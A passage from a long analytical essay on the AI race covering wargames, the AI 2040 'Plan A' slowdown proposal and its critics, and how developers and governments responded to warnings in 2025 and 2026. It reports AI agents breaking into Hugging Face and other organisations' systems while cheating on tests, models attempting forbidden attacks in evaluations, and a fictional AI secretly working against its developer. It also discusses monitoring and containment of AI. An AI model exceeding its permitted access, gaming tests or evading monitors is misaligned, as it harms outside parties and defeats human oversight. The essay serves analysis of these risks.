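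Most sessions end with someone building superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. In some sessions the governments barely react and the leading company ends up in charge. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. The group describes these outcomes but doesn't count them, so readers can't tell how often players saw a warning and stopped.

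Even an exact count of the groups that chose to race would be hard to interpret. The game starts after the theft, when the race is already close and the players have lost any chance to slow down earlier. Earlier sessions also helped shape the scenario that new sessions start from. If most groups race from there, that is some evidence about what would happen in April 2027 as Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine it, but much weaker evidence that the world will reach that point.

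### What a game can and can't show

The players in all these games chose to spend an afternoon on a simulated AI crisis, so they probably take the idea more seriously than the average cabinet minister does. RAND invited some because they had shown an interest in AI policy and others because its own AI experts recommended them, though it deliberately included people without technical backgrounds. The AI Futures Project runs its exercise for people who request it through a form.

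Players in these games have nothing real at stake, and it is hard to say which way this pushes the results. Games may make restraint look too easy, because a player who pauses doesn't lose an election or a billion dollars of investment. They may also make recklessness look too common, because racing in a game risks no one's life and may be more exciting. Players also know the session will end in a few hours, so they have less reason to protect a reputation for keeping agreements.

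Small samples are another problem. Suppose all six groups in RAND's scenario about the Chinese programme had chosen to race. That result would occur by chance about one time in 20 even if only 61% of all such groups would race (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Forty-three games would largely solve this problem, but they wouldn't correct for rules that encourage racing. RAND uses its early runs to find the questions officials would need answered and the plans they would wish they had, not to estimate how often governments would make a particular choice.

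Games are better suited to that job, because an idea can be useful even if only one group thinks of it. In two of the four cyberattack runs, players brought up how the public would react, including how people might defend themselves against the machines. A designer working alone can easily miss such things, as CFG at first missed the possibility that an arms race might settle into a long standoff.

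A game could also test competitive pressure directly. RAND's format takes two hours and needs no preparation from the players, so it would be fairly easy to give many groups the same ambiguous evidence that an American AI is misaligned. A randomly chosen half of the groups would hear that China was two months behind, and the rest would hear that it was two years behind. If both halves asked for a pause equally often, the size of the lead would matter less to such players than OpenBrain's executives claim.

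## AI 2040: a scenario written to recommend a policy

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's story about how the AI race could stop. It starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027* and follows the United States to a choice in 2029 between five plans, labelled A, B, C, D and S. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a *verified slowdown*, in which the two sides agree to slow AI development and each can check that the other is keeping the agreement. Plan D is what happens if nobody slows down.

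### Plan D: the companies race on

In the years before the choice, politicians talk about AI a great deal but change little. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a transparency law that Congress passes in 2027 to little effect, and a 2028 election dominated by AI. If the government then lets the race continue, the companies fully automate their own research in 2030.

A Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, lists three risks. The companies do little alignment work during the intelligence explosion, so there is a high risk that people lose control of the resulting superintelligence. Other countries fear that the leader will dominate them, so they have a strong reason to hack or sabotage the leader's data centres, or even start a war, before it can use its AI. If the AI is obedient, a handful of people, or just one, will command the world's only army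 of superintelligences for some months.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand all this and are going ahead anyway. Perhaps they see themselves as the lesser evil and expect to use the power more responsibly than Xi Jinping or a rival executive would.

This is speculation about private motives, and AI 2040 presents it as such. If it is right, clearer warnings would not be enough to stop the race. OpenBrain's executives could say that the evidence against Agent-4 was inconclusive. But an executive who already accepts the danger, and carries on because someone worse would otherwise win, needs to know that the rival has stopped too before stopping. All four chief executives can reason this way about one another at the same time.

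According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third, so the company would slow down by about one month. A show of hands is weak evidence of how much caution to expect, but roughly 40% of the audience worked at leading AI companies.

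### Sabotage, a short pause or a complete halt

In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra lead to slow down and work on safety. AI 2040 says this might give more time than Plan C, but it would risk a war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

In Plan C, the leading company uses up part of its lead by pausing just before it automates its research. Competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can devote 20% of their computing power to safety and still outpace China.

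Plan S is an indefinite halt. The blogger thezvi explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors sympathise with it but expect such a deal to be unstable and hard to win support for.

They don't expect Plan A to happen either. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

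### The 2029 agreement

Plan A begins when the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Several AI scares have convinced the American government that it is losing control, but its analysts keep warning that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but is not a listed author this time, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that Chinese leaders share many of the American worries and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

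The rules for the first year are crude because they have to be easy to check. All new training stops, though people can keep using existing models. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Most of the world joins by the end of the year. Each government regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and the others can see whether it is doing so.

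This deals with the fear of losing the lead to China, which kept Agent-4 running. If DeepCent had to stop training on the same day as OpenBrain and its American competitors, and American inspectors could confirm it, OpenBrain could investigate a suspicious system without falling behind.

### Finding the chips

The agreement accomplishes little if either country can train a powerful AI in secret. Software is easy to hide, so Plan A controls the specialised chips that run it. Only a few companies can design these chips and a few factories can make them. Both governments would order the factories to supply licensed customers only, and send auditors to check that they comply.

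Existing chips are harder to control. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors would use sales records to find many of the others. The owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could monitor what the chips were doing.

Alexander reports the authors' estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. But Hamamoto notes that in the story itself, each side is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

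If China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, its monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to one. With the same software, a training run that took three months on the monitored chips would take more than 16 years on the hidden ones, though better software would shorten this. "AI 2040" calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage.

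OpenBrain had a two-month lead when it decided what to do about Agent-4. A government that trusted the 98.5% figure could spend years investigating a warning before a hidden competitor caught up. But it couldn't wait forever, and the remaining 1.5% is one reason AI 2040 recommends finishing the work within a decade or two.

### Open research and a shared limit

Training resumes in 2030 under a limit on how capable an AI can be, which America and China raise together. By 2035 the best systems match top human experts in every field. The limit then stays fixed while people and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Since the AIs may be misaligned, they run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Regulators gradually relax the limit in 2040, ten years after superintelligence would otherwise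 have arrived.

The limit removes the reward for ignoring a warning, because a company that dismissed its safety team's memo could not use the time it saved to build a better system than its rivals had. Developers also slow down whenever they need to be more careful to reach high confidence that a system is safe, which changes the burden of proof.

Companies must also publish almost everything about how they train their AIs, while customers' conversations stay private. This makes a warning harder to suppress. If OpenBrain had published its research, academics and rival companies, who had no stake in keeping Agent-4 running, could have examined the evidence against it without waiting for a leak. A rival might exaggerate the danger, but others could check its claims against the published research. Ajeya Cotra supports this part of the plan in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency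 would be nice*, subtitled "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

Open research also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leading ones, so nobody can expect to control the only superintelligence by racing. Company leaders would no longer have to fear that a worse person will win, but they would also know, when deciding whether to support the agreement, that they could not gain that control themselves. Kokotajlo expects them to dislike the transparency rules, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*.

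### Writing a policy out as a story

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story with specific dates partly to test the plan. In this test, called *scenario scrutiny*, a policy's supporters try to write a detailed and plausible account of how it succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test or turn out to have worse side effects than their supporters admitted. It suspects few people try the test because they have little to gain from finding faults in their own proposals.

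Anyone writing a scenario in which a treaty simply stops both countries from training more capable AIs has to describe the treaty's fourth year. By then the chip factories have kept working, so both countries have far more computing power than before and would race much faster if the treaty collapsed.

AI 2040's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". As Hamamoto describes it, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's centres are exposed to the other's military. If the deal broke down, America and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Both countries would then be roughly back where they were before the deal.

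This arrangement may well not work. One critic quoted by thezvi could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if America had chosen Canada as a soft target. But the proposal is specific enough for critics to attack. Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked out the rival proposals in similar depth, which makes them more likely to contain hidden contradictions. He wants other people to write competing scenarios.

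How strict the test is depends on what the writer assumes. In Plan A, America makes good choices by assumption, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat if they would gain from it. The scenario therefore tests whether China would accept an American offer and keep to the deal, but not whether America would make the offer.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, criticised its "selective optimism" because readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. thezvi replied that any story has to follow one path out of many. Larsen pointed readers to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones.

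### Whether the two governments would agree

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo's reply defended the document without making an agreement more likely. He said that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would write something more inspiring.

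His better answer is that an American president will panic about AI at some point and will need a plan that people have already discussed. Talks have also become less far-fetched. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

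A more serious difficulty is that America is winning. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country behind might welcome monitoring but the leader would have little reason to join. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that winning is worth less to Americans than it appears, because AI is dangerous to its owner in ways that nuclear weapons are not. A country's own missiles are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on people. Superintelligence would also be very useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator at home, which missiles are not.

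This works only if the president believes Agent-4 is dangerous. Inspections can remove the fear that China will cheat, but they can't convince anyone of that danger. A president who thought the AIs were obedient could still ask why America should stop when it was winning.

Csaba Tóth, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubts that politicians will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028. If they do become frightened, he thinks they may take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. He finds it hard to believe that a government worried enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands.

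By late July, Kokotajlo had moved towards an easier start, in which America would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so he expects slowing America would slow China too.

### Whether inspectors could check

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

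War on the Rocks uses this history to argue that better checks on AI may create new problems. Each extra inspection reassures but can also expose secrets, while limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. Plan A avoids part of this problem because a country that publishes its AI research has fewer secrets to lose. However, the leading country must first give those secrets away, and people running a hidden project could read them too.

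The monitoring equipment isn't ready yet. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The tools should be affordable, since Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at a few billion dollars for the first equipment and perhaps 0.1–1% extra for each new data centre.

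In November the group proposed a smaller first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report how much computing power they use for AI research, for safety and for customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company devotes 66% of its computing power to making AI more capable if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures.

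Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they still want the United States to develop verification technology faster in case it needs an agreement later.

### Growth, dividends and chip inspectors

The economy in Plan A grows by about 50% in 2032. By 2035 every American adult receives about $1 million a year from a "citizen's dividend", which the government funds with fees on computing power and robots. A year or two later, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom thezvi quotes, found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start.

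AI 2040 takes these figures from its own economic model and says they are uncertain. It is confident only that AI will transform the economy. thezvi finds the figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the inspections and the limit on capability. But the plan relies on the dividend to help keep the agreement popular, so smaller payments could make it less stable. If AI turns out to be far less powerful than AI 2040 expects, the agreement may be unnecessary.

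Other critics call the controls themselves an "Orwellian dystopia". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have similar duties, and he guesses chip prices would rise by a few percent.

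The comparison suits the paperwork better than it suits another rule on his list, which would eventually let either America or China halt the chips in any data centre. No foreign government has that power over an American pharmacy. Plan A spreads AI across many companies, but those two governments set the limit for everyone. Alexander describes the other member countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

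### Whether a longer halt would be better

Some of the plan's most sympathetic critics think it doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he prefers Plan S. He expects people who use AIs to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full halt.

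His colleagues at MIRI, including Scher and Abecassis, have drafted an agreement of that kind. It proposes a coalition led by America and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait that long. Treaties break down. The START and New START nuclear agreements lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A hidden project would eventually catch up. Chips and training methods also keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have little chance of finding every project.

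Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a danger in waiting while computing power grows. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

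The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are supposed to prevent this, but that will work only if both governments destroy them during a crisis. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

Rodriguez and Cox point out that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. That partly answers Soares, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for not waiting. By the late 2030s the agreement might be weakening and a hidden project might be getting close. If researchers then warned that alignment was still unsolved, officials would have the same reason to carry on that OpenBrain had. Plan S would have to last even longer, but under it governments could stop making new chips, which would make a collapse less dangerous.

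## How developers and governments answered real warnings in 2025 and 2026

Real developers and officials faced smaller versions of OpenBrain's choice in 2025 and 2026. Some carried on, much as the scenarios predict. But Anthropic kept a powerful model off general sale, OpenAI stopped part of its training, and the American government forced two models off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had already written safety rules that made allowances for competition.

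### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities are in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified them.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that a careless release by another developer would raise the risk for everyone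 and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

Critics immediately objected to the provision, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, the provision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

OpenAI's reasoning works best for misuse. A terrorist looking for help will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if a rival already offers one, slightly weaker safeguards at OpenAI may make little difference. The reasoning is much worse for misalignment, because a second dangerous system adds to the danger from the first. If the rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6%. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until its own chance is 4%, it is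 still more careful than the rival, but the total rises to about 9%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

OpenAI didn't invoke the provision when it explained its decisions about its own models in August and September 2026.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. It now lists the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

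Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

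Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported another statement in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

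Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. It makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind, which is OpenBrain's position in October 2027. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that position.

Anthropic added stricter safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. It first applied these in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and found the modest burden reasonable. By 2026, however, it was unwilling to promise that it would accept a much larger burden.

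### Mythos and the June order

On April 7, six weeks after changing its policy, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic responded to this finding by restricting access to Mythos instead of selling it to everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits the disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

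That decision probably cost Anthropic some sales, and it counts against the idea that companies always release what they can. But it doesn't show that a company would slow its research, since OpenBrain also holds back Agent-2 while using it for research. On June 4 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The same day, it became the first leading developer to call for a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development.

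Eight days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

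Officials gave only a partial explanation. The government didn't publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits the lifting of the controls to safeguards that Anthropic added, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it is unclear why officials changed their minds. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

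The US government's order took Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. A government that cared only about beating China would be unlikely to do that to a leading American company. However, the order was aimed at foreign users, and a government trying to protect its lead would also want to keep its best AI away from them. Anthropic could keep training new models throughout. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its newest model, to vetted partners, according to DW.

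### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents breaking their restrictions in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5 OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed the problems it found and resumed testing. The people leading the investigation didn't understand the significance of the agents' behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

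These decisions look like OpenBrain's, but the people who made them knew much less than OpenBrain's leaders, who read a memo about Agent-4, discuss China and vote. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames poor escalation and gaps in the company's monitoring, and doesn't mention pressure from a rival. OpenAI had not used its main monitoring system on these tests. When it later ran the system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

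Competition may have contributed indirectly, since a company in less of a hurry might have monitored every test from the start. OpenAI also has an interest in describing the failure as procedural. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the decisions of May and June.

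The agents were cheating on a difficult test, and OpenAI found no plot like Agent-4's. The monitoring system could have caught the agents because they reasoned in words.

### Disclosure and investigation

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI linked it to one of its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's cooperation. But according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the rogue agent until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, admitting that it had missed signals that should have led to an earlier response.

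OpenAI was less open about another incident, in which its agents had targeted a wiki. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say when it had learned of the attack. If the employees are right, OpenAI hid a warning from the public much as OpenBrain does. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits would explain this at least as well as competition would.

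Days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests in which it had mistakenly given them internet access (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and Meta said that one of its models had also hacked a real system.

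Politicians and state officials reacted within weeks. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve its documents.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and isolated the research model that was mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, more than five weeks after discovering the breach.

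In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whereas OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, put it on worried employees.

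OpenAI also had a warning about Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for hacking and was slowing the model's release. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

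A week later, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI was therefore pausing unilaterally, a step that OpenBrain's executives reject in the scenario, while its closest competitor publicly declined to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) still reported that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's pause covered only part of its training and lasted two weeks, about a quarter of OpenBrain's two-month lead.

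OpenAI had several reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems had recently left, as had several other people working on safety and ethics. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so competition may have encouraged caution in this case.

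The 2025 rule required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued others under tighter security while it rewrote the framework that contained the rule. On September 1, four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to restrict access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, and has since released it.

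Part of its evidence was a test based on the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had paid special attention to this kind of behaviour when training Astra, so the result could mean that Astra respects its limits or that it has learned which breaches people look for, as Cotra's Alex does. Such a large improvement still matters, because the July agents did their damage without any long-term plan.

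### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed the letter, and that both companies welcomed it.

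The letter is direct evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure the scenarios describe. But the signatories asked for mechanisms to slow down later, without asking their own employers to slow down now. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, went further in a comment, saying he wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

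Jacob Coxon was less sympathetic to the argument about rivals. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and left two months before he would have received his shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

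Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said researchers see the dangers and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and suggested that preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

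Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

In the scenario, the public learns about Agent-4 only from a leak, but Hubinger said something almost as alarming openly on social media while working for the company. The AI Futures Project had guessed that the leaders of AI companies understand the danger and carry on because someone worse might win. Coxon's account of his colleagues suggests that researchers reason the same way. But he had already decided to leave, and other employees might describe their motives differently.

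### The chief executives ask for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea of pacing development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

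Amodei wrote that the companies could slow down by no more than America's lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. His limit resembles Plan C in *AI 2040*, in which a company uses part of its lead for safety work. If the lead were six months and the safety work took a year, the companies would have to speed up again under Amodei's limit with half the work left.

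The leaders also had political reasons to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, voters were frightened, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests putting safety first in public might have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies from competitors, or an "election-season psyop".

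His dare wouldn't show whether a company was sincere. A company that wanted rules to protect its business would refuse to slow down alone, but a sincerely frightened one might also refuse because it feared a less careful rival. An action that goes against a company's own business interests is better evidence of its motives. Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and the company had already paused some of its training.

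### How much competition explains

Companies mentioned competitors most often when they were deciding what to promise. OpenAI's 2025 provision, Anthropic's new policy and Amodei's essay all concern what a company should do if a rival doesn't slow down. When companies explained how they had handled particular incidents, they mostly gave other reasons, such as a misread alert or inadequate monitoring.

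Competition may matter less in daily decisions than it does in the scenarios. It could also have its effect earlier, when managers decide how many people work on safety and how much computing power to use for monitoring. An engineer who dismisses an alert at night probably isn't thinking about China, but someone may have kept the monitoring system small to save money or time. Internal budgets and messages could show whether this happened at OpenAI, and the state investigations might make some of them public.

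The timing of OpenAI's pause resembles CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario more than *AI 2027*. In "Diplomacy", governments act only after Nova's thefts. OpenAI kept working through the confusing signs of May and June, and stopped some of its work after its agents had broken into another company. Astra is an exception, because OpenAI slowed that model in response to test results before it had harmed anyone.

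OpenBrain's executives must decide whether to risk their company's lead when they have evidence, which they can't confirm, that its AI is secretly working against it. No real company is known to have faced all of that choice. Altman told a journalist in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but OpenAI hasn't described evidence that any of them was secretly working against it. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, and none of the companies reported losing its place to a rival as a result.

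## Does a race make it rational to continue?

The executives who keep Agent-4 running don't claim to know that it is safe. They claim that stopping would be worse. Their argument has five premises:

- A rival is close behind.
- Whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains decisive power over everyone else.
- The rival's victory would be worse than one's own.
- A pause would give up the lead.
- No agreement is available that would make the rival stop too.

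Even if all five are true, whether it is rational to continue depends on how dangerous the AI is, because nobody gains by being the first to build an AI that kills everyone.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still win, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue the opposite case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), write that the essay has reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

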